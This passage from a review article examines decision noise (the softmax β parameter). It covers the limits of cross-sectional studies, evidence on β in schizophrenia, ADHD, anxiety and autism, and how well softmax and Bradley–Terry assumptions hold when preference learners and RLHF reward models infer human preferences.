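Nearly all these studies are cross-sectional. They test people of different ages once, so the groups can differ in more than age. In Lin and colleagues' first experiment, the younger participants had 17 years of education on average and the older ones 14. Healthy volunteers in their sixties may also be in better shape than most people their age, which would hide a decline.

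An average curve can also misrepresent how individuals change. Suppose every child's β jumps from 2 to 8 on a single day, at some age between 8 and 14. If those ages are evenly spread, the group average rises smoothly by 1 a year. Cross-sectional data also cannot show which change came first. Scholz and colleagues report that falling noise mediates the growth of more sophisticated choices between ages 12 and 42, but their data are also compatible with better strategies making choices look less noisy.

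Testing the same children repeatedly would show how each child changes, but they may improve through practice, as adults did in Zorowitz and colleagues' robot game. Researchers could separate the effects of practice and age by comparing the retested children with others of the same age who are new to the task.

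## Is decision noise a marker of schizophrenia, ADHD or anxiety?

Researchers have reported a lower β, meaning noisier choices, in people with schizophrenia, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and mood and anxiety disorders. Most of these differences are modest, and some may come from medication or from models that fit patients' choices poorly. So far, β is not a useful marker of any of these conditions.

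A computational marker is a fitted parameter that a clinician could use much like a blood test. It would have to differ between people with and without a condition, and it should not differ just as much in every other condition. The estimate would have to be precise enough for the clinician to learn something about one person. It would also have to predict something useful, such as who will relapse or benefit from a drug, better than a short interview does.

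### From group averages to individuals

Suppose β follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 in both patients and healthy controls, and averages 5 in patients and 6 in controls. The averages then differ by half a standard deviation. If the groups are equally large, the best cutoff is halfway between the averages, at 5.5. About 60% of patients fall below it and about 60% of controls fall above it, so a clinician who used it would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. About 31% of patients have a higher β than the average control.

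If two groups' means differ by d standard deviations, the share of correct classifications is Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Classifying 80% correctly requires a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations, and 90% requires about 2.6.

Screening is harder still because most people do not have the condition. If 50 people in 1,000 have it, the same cutoff picks out 30 of them along with 381 healthy people, so 93% of the positive results are wrong.

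More precise measurement would help only a little. If β has a retest reliability of 0.5, a true difference of 0.71 standard deviations is measured as only 0.5. Measuring β perfectly would raise the share of correct classifications from 60% to 64%.

### Schizophrenia and early psychosis

People with schizophrenia often switch between options more than other people do. *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* covers ten studies of psychosis, and eight of them found more exploration in patients.

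*Increased random exploration in schizophrenia is associated with inflammation* (Cathomas, Klaus and colleagues, 2021) compared 45 people with schizophrenia and 19 controls on a three-option restless bandit task. Patients won fewer points and scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on random exploration. With so few controls, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 0.1 to 1.2. The groups did not clearly differ in directed exploration.

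But the same review describes a study in which 108 patients showed no difference in random exploration on the Horizon Task. Payoffs usually stay on the screen in that task, so patients may choose less consistently mainly when they have to remember payoffs or keep up with changes.

Chen, Knep and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond reward learning deficits*, studied switching between options in 75 people with early psychosis and 68 controls. Participants made 200 choices among three options whose chances of winning drifted, and most returned about three weeks later for 300 more. Patients won about as often as controls but switched more, even after a win.

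The researchers described the choices with two hidden states. In the "exploit" state a person repeats one option, and in the "explore" state they choose among all three with equal probability. In the first session, the model labelled 37% of patients' choices and 27% of controls' choices as exploration. Patients were more likely than controls to leave the exploit state (p = 0.005) but about as likely to enter it (p = 0.405). They seemed to settle on an option as readily as controls did but had trouble staying with it.

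This explore state is defined the same way as the random state in the model of inattention described earlier, so a spell of distraction would also count as exploration. Patients completed as many trials as controls and responded only slightly more slowly, which makes general disengagement less likely but doesn't rule out brief lapses.

Chen and colleagues also fitted a Kalman filter with a softmax, an uncertainty bonus and a tendency to repeat choices. The bonus was larger in patients (p = 0.008). The difference in β was about a third of a standard deviation and was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

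The Kalman filter used the same learning settings for everyone. It also assumed that the chances of winning drifted with a variance of 0.1 per trial, roughly a hundred times the true variance. If patients expected more change than controls, the model could have represented this only as a larger uncertainty bonus or a lower β.

### When the model does not fit the patients

In *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* (2022), Katthagen, Fromm and colleagues warn that high decision noise can mean the researcher fitted the wrong model, for instance because patients used a simple rule. Suppose two machines pay on 80% and 20% of plays, and a patient always stays after a win and switches after a loss. In the long run, the patient picks the better machine 80% of the time. As in the first section's example, softmax then gives a β of about 2.3, even though the patient never chooses at random.

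In *Striatal dysfunction during reversal learning in unmedicated schizophrenia patients*, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2014) tested 24 patients and 24 controls on a reversal task. Their best model, which inferred when the options had switched, described 22 of the controls well but only 13 of the patients. Sensitivity to reward, which plays the role of β, was lower than in controls only among the patients the model described badly. Their low sensitivity may reflect real indifference to the rewards or a strategy the model could not represent.

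Another possibility is that patients expect too much change. Someone who thinks the options may have just reversed has a good reason to switch after one loss. *Overestimating environmental volatility increases switching behavior* (Deserno, Boehme and colleagues, 2018) compared 46 medicated patients with 43 controls and linked the patients' extra switching to this belief. Katthagen and colleagues found signs of the same belief in several other studies.

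However, a constantly high learning rate doesn't fully explain patients' behavior. Katthagen and colleagues describe an experiment by Nassar's group in which 94 patients and 33 controls repeatedly predicted the position of a hidden helicopter. Patients more often ignored new evidence almost completely or replaced their old estimate with it, and less often adjusted their estimate moderately. Participants gave their estimates directly, so this pattern does not depend on a softmax rule. In a bandit task, both extremes would appear partly as decision noise if the fitted model had only one learning rate.

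### Medication

Most people with schizophrenia take antipsychotics, which block dopamine receptors, so a low β in patients could be a drug effect like the one in rats.

Some evidence suggests that medication does not explain the greater decision noise in schizophrenia. Schlagenhauf and colleagues found that unmedicated patients also switched too much. A comparison of 120 medicated and 44 unmedicated people with schizophrenia, along with bipolar patients and healthy controls, found greater decision noise in the unmedicated group. Cathomas and colleagues found no significant correlation between antipsychotic dose and any task measure.

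None of this evidence is conclusive, because doctors and patients choose the medication. Sicker people may receive higher doses, which could hide a drug effect, and unmedicated people may differ from medicated people in many other ways. A study that tested the same patients before and after they started treatment, and included a control group to account for practice, would be more informative.

### ADHD

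Hauser, Iannaccone and colleagues (2014), in *Role of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Impaired Decision Making*, tested 20 adolescents with ADHD and 20 without, aged 12 to 16. In their reversal task, one option won 80% of the time and the other 20%. The average β was 4.83 in the ADHD group and 6.04 in the controls (p = 0.02), a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations.

The researchers compared a simple model with a fixed learning rate to a flexible one that learns faster when the payoffs seem to be changing. The flexible model fit the controls better, while the simple one fit the ADHD group better. The reported β values come from the flexible model, so some of the apparent noise in ADHD may reflect a poor fit.

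Fourteen of the adolescents with ADHD normally took methylphenidate, a stimulant that raises dopamine and noradrenaline, and stopped at least 48 hours before the test. This avoids a direct drug effect, but earlier treatment or stopping the drug could still have affected the results. The ADHD group also had more past or current mood disorders (six cases versus one).

Hauser and others later proposed that ADHD involves low neural gain, meaning that brain cells respond too weakly to their input, which would lower β. Low gain should affect other signals too, so behaviour should be more variable well beyond learning tasks. In the 2014 study, response times were no more variable in the ADHD group. This does not fit the prediction well, but 20 people per group may be too few to detect a difference.

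Impulsivity is common in ADHD, so studies of it bear indirectly on the question. *Impulsivity Relates to Multi-Trial Choice Strategy in Probabilistic Reversal Learning* reports no effect of impulsivity on overall performance, switching or the parameters of its learning models. More impulsive people did differ in how they judged whether a bad outcome was due to chance or a reversal. People with ADHD also tend to seek novelty, which would appear as noise in a softmax model without a novelty term.

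### Anxiety and depression

*Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) combined 27 studies of 3,085 people, including 1,242 patients. The studies used different tasks and models, and no parameter appeared in all of them, so Pike and Robinson ran a conventional meta-analysis and then applied a new simulation-based method.

They used each participant's fitted parameters to simulate that person's choices in five standard tasks. They then fitted the same set of learning models to all the simulated choices and averaged each parameter across the models, giving more weight to models that fitted better. The table shows the differences between patients and controls, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean higher values in patients.

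| Parameter | Conventional method | Studies reporting it | Simulation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | −0.215 | 19 | 0.003 |
| Single learning rate | 0.196 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Learning rate for rewards | −0.152 | 14 | −0.021 |
| Learning rate for punishments | −0.037 | 14 | 0.107 |

Only the difference in β was significant with the conventional method, but that difference disappeared with simulation. The largest difference was then that patients learned faster from punishments.

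The simulation's 95% interval for the punishment learning rate is narrow (0.107 to 0.108) because a computer can generate millions of choices. The interval does not show how much the result would change with different patients.

The simulations are also weak evidence that β is normal. If patients in the original studies had a low β, their simulated choices should be noisier too. The difference would disappear only if it showed up in other parameters in the new fits or if β was estimated poorly. Pike and Robinson found that their procedure did not recover differences in sensitivity very well. They also found a larger difference in β when they controlled for study quality.

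Combining patients with different symptoms could also hide opposing effects. In *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023) separated physical symptoms, such as sweating and trembling, from worry, negative mood and low self-esteem. They tested 501 people online and then another 484, not selected for a diagnosis. They fitted Gershman's hybrid model to participants' choices between machines labelled "stable" or "fluctuating".

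People with more somatic (physical) anxiety were less drawn to the uncertain machine in both experiments. One extra standard deviation of somatic anxiety lowered the weight on relative uncertainty by about half in the first experiment and a quarter in the second. The evidence was modest each time (p = 0.034 and 0.032, uncorrected for multiple tests), but the result replicated.

People with more somatic anxiety also made less noisy choices. The weight on the value difference, the closest equivalent to β, was about 14% higher in the first experiment and 17% higher in the second for each standard deviation increase in somatic anxiety. If anxiety simply made people choose at random, the weight would be expected to fall.

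Each of these effects applies when the other three factors stay the same. If we take the estimates at face value, a person one standard deviation higher on all four factors would have a value weight only about 5% higher. This may help explain why questionnaires that mix different kinds of anxiety often show no relationship. Fan and colleagues cite two such null results for directed exploration, and Witte and colleagues found no link between their common exploration factor and symptoms of anxiety or depression.

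Anxiety may also change what people expect. In *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023) tested 427 people online early in the COVID-19 pandemic. When the best option changed without warning, people who felt more anxious learned less well and more often abandoned a good option after a misleading loss. A model that inferred hidden changes fitted the data better than ordinary learning models, and in its fits, greater anxiety was associated with expecting more change.

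When the experimenters announced each change, anxiety had no clear effect on learning. A general increase in choice noise should have harmed performance in both versions, so this result supports the explanation based on expected change. Depression scores did not predict learning in either version.

A smaller study does link noise to anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure. In *Anhedonia and anxiety underlying depressive symptomatology have distinct effects on reward-based decision-making*, Harlé, Guo and colleagues (2017) gave 53 students a two-option bandit task. A rule of staying after wins and switching after losses described 24 of them better than a model that learned values. Among the other 29, greater anhedonia was associated with noisier choices (correlation of −0.52 with a parameter similar to β; rough 95% interval −0.74 to −0.19). The 24 students who followed the simpler rule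 showed no such relationship, so a single softmax analysis of everyone would have mixed two different groups.

### Comparing the conditions

Autistic people also switched more than others, by 0.32 standard deviations, in an updated meta-analysis reported in *Choice behavior in autistic adults*. The table shows how well such differences would classify individuals if the groups were the same size and their scores followed bell curves of the same width.

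| Condition | Measure | Difference in standard deviations | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | Random exploration | 0.65 | 63% |
| Early psychosis | β | About 0.33 | 56% |
| ADHD | β | 0.44 | 59% |
| Mood and anxiety disorders, conventional method | β | 0.22 | 54% |
| Mood and anxiety disorders, simulation method | β | 0.00 | 50% |
| Autism | Switching | 0.32 | 56% |

These measures are not interchangeable, and the smaller studies have wide intervals, so the order of the conditions means little. The table also compares patients only with controls, whereas a clinician usually has to decide between several diagnoses. Two conditions that lower β by similar amounts would be even harder to tell apart from each other than from controls.

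If β is low in several conditions, it may reflect general difficulty with demanding tasks. This would fit Moutoussis and colleagues' finding that low noise is part of a broader "decision acuity". When Chen and colleagues grouped their participants by noise, response to uncertainty and three cognitive tests, the noisiest group also had the weakest cognitive scores. Katthagen and colleagues cite a study of people with psychosis in which noisier responses went with lower IQ. But Cathomas and colleagues found no correlation between their task measures and cognitive scores in schizophrenia, so general ability is unlikely to explain every result.

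The links with particular symptoms are inconsistent too. In Chen and colleagues' patients, noise correlated with negative symptoms, such as low motivation and reduced emotional expression. In Cathomas and colleagues' patients, random exploration correlated with disorganisation but not with negative symptoms. In Schlagenhauf and colleagues' study, patients whose choices the model fitted poorly tended to have more severe positive symptoms, which include hallucinations and delusions.

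Even a parameter that overlaps between diagnoses could help clinicians if it predicted how patients would fare. In Chen and colleagues' data, patients who more readily left the exploit state functioned worse at work, school or home. The correlation was −0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation in functioning, but the researchers measured both at about the same time. Showing that the task predicts later outcomes would require following patients over time and checking whether it improves predictions based on their symptoms, cognitive scores and current functioning.

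## Do these findings support the noise model used to infer people's preferences?

Algorithms that infer people's preferences usually assume that people choose by softmax. The laboratory evidence supports softmax as a rough description of how choices depend on value, but it gives much less support to the assumptions that usually come with it, especially that people already know what each option is worth. When these assumptions fail, the algorithm often gets only the strength of a preference wrong, but sometimes it ranks the worse option above the better one.

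### What a preference learner assumes

A preference learner searches for the rewards that make a person's observed choices most probable. In inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour, the usual model of those choices is a softmax over the true rewards instead of the values the person has learned. If a choice has later consequences, its reward includes whatever the person can expect from them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) says that most of this work assumes noisily optimal behaviour and unchanging preferences. Under this assumption, people can make mistakes even though they already know the rewards.

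The algorithm often does not estimate β, because reward size and β have the same effect on choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets the temperature to 1, which it describes as standard. In one derivation of the paper's model, the Gumbel disturbances are independent, so errors on one choice do not predict errors on the next.

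Developers of language models use the two-option version, called the Bradley–Terry model. A rater reads a prompt x and two responses, y1 and y2, and picks the better response. The model assumes that

P(y1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))))

where r is a reward model, usually a neural network that gives each response a score. There is no β in the formula because it is set to 1. If raters prefer one response 75% of the time, its score should be 1.1 higher than the other's, and if they prefer it 95% of the time, 2.9 higher. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

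### How well the assumptions hold up

The findings best support the shape of the softmax curve. People and monkeys make more mistakes when values are close, and softmax predicted human choices better than epsilon-greedy did. But some choices seem not to depend on value, and these lapses matter most when preferences are strong. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that Bradley–Terry predictions become very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities they are based on when those probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

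For example, a rater who never answers at random might prefer A to B 99.99% of the time and B to C 2% of the time. Under the model, these rates imply a 99.5% preference for A over C. If the rater instead answers at random on 4% of comparisons, the observed rates become 98.0% and 3.9%, and the inferred preference for A over C falls to 67%.

The evidence is against using a single β for everyone. Fitted values differ between people and between tasks, rise with practice, and fall when people have to hurry. Fixing β at 1 is harmless for one person in one unchanging situation, because it only sets the units of reward, but it can do harm when a preference learner combines data from different people or situations.

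Suppose three texts, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 0 and 1. Raters with a β of 1 compare A with B and choose A 88% of the time, while raters with a β of 4 compare C with B and choose C 98% of the time. A reward model fitted with β = 1 for all raters gives A a score of 2 and C a score of 4 relative to B, so it ranks C above A. Assigning raters to pairs at random would prevent this reversal, unless some texts are harder to judge than others.

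Raters may also disagree about what is good. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning for language models, cites a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot identify the different types of rater in a mixed group, so rankings of three or more are needed. The review also notes that a person's preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

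The findings also give weak support to the assumption that errors are independent. Errors in learned values last for several trials, inattention probably comes in spells, and people repeat some of their mistakes when they face the same problem again. More data averages out independent errors but not shared biases. If raters unconsciously add 0.5 to the score of any response that sounds confident, ten thousand more comparisons will only make the reward model's estimate of that bonus more precise.

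### From slot machines to texts

Most of this evidence comes from people learning from rewards. A rater sees both responses and usually gets no payoff that shows whether the choice was right, so raters have less reason to explore and don't need to remember past payoffs. Rating therefore lacks much of the learning noise found in bandit tasks, which may make β steadier, as it seemed to be in Schurr and colleagues' study of choices between stated sums of money.

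Judging two long texts may be more like Drugowitsch and colleagues' card task, where most errors came from weighing the evidence. Raters can also miss a false statement or misunderstand an argument, and then prefer the worse response even if they follow their own estimates perfectly. The laboratory studies show that such errors can look like random choice, but a β or a learning rate from a slot machine game is little help in estimating how often raters make them.

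Some people are still learning while their preferences are being inferred. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) point out that people who label images or rank demonstrations may not fully understand their instructions at first, and that music listeners cannot know how much they like a genre until they try it. The bandit evidence applies most directly to cases like the music listeners, where an algorithm records people's choices as they try things and find out what they like.

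### Inferring the preferences of someone still learning

For example, a person might choose between two genres of music whose true average rewards are 0.8 and 0.2. The person learns by the delta rule with α = 0.1 and chooses by the softmax rule with β = 5. Both estimated values start at zero. For simplicity, each sample of a genre gives exactly its average reward.

After n samples, a genre's learned value is its true reward times 1 − 0.9^n. Five samples of each genre give learned values of 0.33 and 0.08, so the person picks the better genre 77% of the time. An observer who knows that β is 5 but assumes that the person already knows both rewards would calculate the gap between the rewards as ln(0.77/0.23)/5, or about 0.25, when it is actually 0.6.

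| Samples of each genre | Person picks the better genre | Gap the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.39 |
| 20 | 93% | 0.53 |
| Very many | 95% | 0.60 |

The observer has the right choice rule and the right β, so the error comes entirely from the observer's assumption about what the learner knows. The observer still gets the direction of the preference right, because equal experience shrinks both values by the same proportion.

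Unequal experience can make the observer infer the opposite of the true ranking. Suppose a person has sampled a familiar genre worth 0.5 twenty times and a new one worth 0.8 five times. The person has learned to value them at 0.44 and 0.33, and so picks the familiar genre 64% of the time. The observer concludes that the familiar genre is better by 0.11, when it is worse by 0.3. If a recommender acted on this estimate and offered the familiar genre more often, the person would have fewer chances to discover that the new one is better.

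### Modelling the person as a learner

Chan and colleagues studied this problem with a game they called the assistive multi-armed bandit. A simulated person chooses a slot machine, but a robot can pull a different one instead. The person sees the reward, but the robot sees only the person's choices and has to work out from them which machine is best.

Each game in the experiments lasted 50 rounds and used four machines that paid 1 or nothing. The researchers simulated five kinds of learner and compared robots that knew the learner's rule with robots that assumed the learner already knew the payoffs and picked the best machine except for occasional random choices. The first two columns of numbers in the table come from a separate test, in which an observer estimated the payoffs from five choices, and show the log density that the estimate gave to the true payoffs. The observer's starting beliefs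 score 0, so a negative number means the estimate was worse after seeing the choices than before. The last two columns show how much reward the robot added per game.

| Simulated learner | Estimate, learning modelled | Estimate, learning ignored | Reward added, learning modelled | Reward added, learning ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | 0.95 | 0.13 | 3.75 | −1.97 |
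| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | 0.60 | −0.19 |
| Uncertainty bonus with softmax | 0.03 | −0.30 | 2.43 | 1.28 |
| Near-optimal play | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For three of the five learners, the observer's estimate was worse when it ignored learning than when it had no data. For four of the five, help from a robot that ignored learning was worse than no help. That robot modeled learners as making occasional random choices rather than following softmax, so the experiment tests the assumption about what learners know, not the softmax formula.

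A robot that assumed the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. Epsilon-greedy learners, for example, benefited only when the robot had exactly the right model. Psychologists' work on how people learn could therefore be useful here, although the experiment included no real people.

Giles and Chan found that learners can sometimes reveal more about their preferences than people who are already fully informed. If two buttons each give an apple or a banana at random, someone who knows this presses each button half the time, whichever fruit they prefer. A learner who gets an apple presses the same button again if they prefer apples and switches if they prefer bananas, so their next press reveals their preference.

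In another simulation, learners moved around a grid with 25 possible combinations of rewards, so a pure guess had a 4% chance of being right. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who treated the learner as fully informed gave the true combination a probability barely above 4%. Observers who modelled learning usually did much better, even when they had some details of the learning rule wrong. The observer who assumed full information made its worst inferences from the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before data collection begins.

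How much an observer can learn also depends on how often the person makes inferior choices. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) proves that rewards are easier to estimate from bandit players who explore more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an observer who knows only that a learner's average loss eventually falls to zero can identify the best option but not the values of the others. For example, someone who always picks A might find B almost as good or worthless.

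They get a stronger result for a softmax learner whose value estimates approach the true rewards. An observer can recover the rewards by counting how often the learner picks each option and inverting the softmax formula. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error roughly halves each time the number of choices quadruples.

The result assumes that the observer knows β and that the learner's estimates settle. If rewards are random, the estimates of a delta-rule learner with a constant learning rate never settle. With α = 0.1, the learner's estimate for a machine that pays 1 on 80% of plays keeps fluctuating around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, however long the learner plays.

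Forgetting, like learning, can leave a person with false beliefs. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates a person who sees an object in a maze and has to remember it to know which way to turn later. The person's memory decays, so they sometimes act sensibly on a false belief. An observer could estimate from fewer than 100 steps how fast the memory decayed and what the person currently believed. An assistant could use these estimates to decide whether a reminder would be enough or the person needed direct advice. The method still applies a softmax to the action values implied by the person's beliefs, and the observer has to know the maze and the general form of forgetting in advance.

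### Adding response times

Response times can help a preference learner distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the diffusion model for this. If each boundary is 1 unit from the starting point and a choice counts as +1 or −1, the reward difference equals the average choice divided by the average decision time. The table shows the model's predictions.

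| Reward difference | Picks the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 s |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 s |

To tell a reward difference of 3 from one of 5 using choices alone, we have to detect whether people err once in 400 choices or once in 22,000, whereas their decision times differ by 40%. The estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, and much more slowly when response times are included. Sawarni and colleagues' method did better than choices alone in experiments that included image preferences. However, they simulated the response times from the same diffusion model, so the experiments could not test whether real raters follow it.

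*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) used real response times from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. The model predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, given a few examples from them. With 16 examples, adding response times raised accuracy from 63% to 71%.

Response times have been less useful for text comparisons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranked each rater's comparisons by speed and treated faster choices as stronger preferences. With simulated times, this method matched Bradley–Terry using 61% to 83% of the data. With real times from 227 people who compared language model responses, it performed poorly. These raters also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, which may have hidden any link between speed and preference. Agreement between raters was a better guide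 to preference strength, and using it improved the reward model's score on a separate test by 3 percentage points.

### Softmax as a deliberate approximation

A wrong choice rule can still produce a useful ranking. If a person is more likely to pick the better of two options, but the probability doesn't follow the softmax curve, softmax still gets the direction of the preference right, though not its size. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that this is enough for choosing the best of several language model responses. For that task, a reward model has to rank the responses correctly but doesn't have to predict the raters' choice probabilities accurately.

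When outcomes are uncertain, it matters how much a person prefers one outcome to another, as well as which they prefer. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 0.6 and 1 to a person. Getting the middle outcome for certain is better than an even gamble between the other two, which is worth 0.5 on average. An assistant that estimates the middle outcome at 0.4 ranks the three correctly but wrongly chooses the gamble.

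Even the inferred order of preferences can be wrong if people compare single results rather than averages. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking programs by performance, gives an example in which one program scores 1 on 70% of attempts and 0 on the rest, while another always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The second has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.7, but the first wins 70% of direct comparisons. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the first program higher, and more data only increases the statistical confidence in that ranking.

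Economists have another defence of softmax. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economic models treat the randomness as information that the person has and the researcher does not. For example, a commuter who takes the slower road may have an errand on the way. On this view, evidence that people make mistakes does not directly count against softmax. But the assumption that the randomness is independent across choices may still fail, since the commuter may run the same errand every Tuesday.

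Rawat and Rust also describe how researchers at Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning to infer route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Travellers often know their routes well, so the assumption that people know their options is more plausible here than in a bandit task.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between imitating people's behaviour and finding out what they want. Inferred rewards can be useful for imitation even if they don't match people's real aims. For example, if commuters take a road out of habit, counting the habit as a preference helps to predict their next trip, but it would mislead a planner deciding which road would serve them better. They argue that no realistic model of behaviour will be completely accurate, and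 they derive exact conditions for how far people can depart from softmax and other standard models before the inferred rewards become unreliable. They also cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred rewards, and a more accurate model reduced them.
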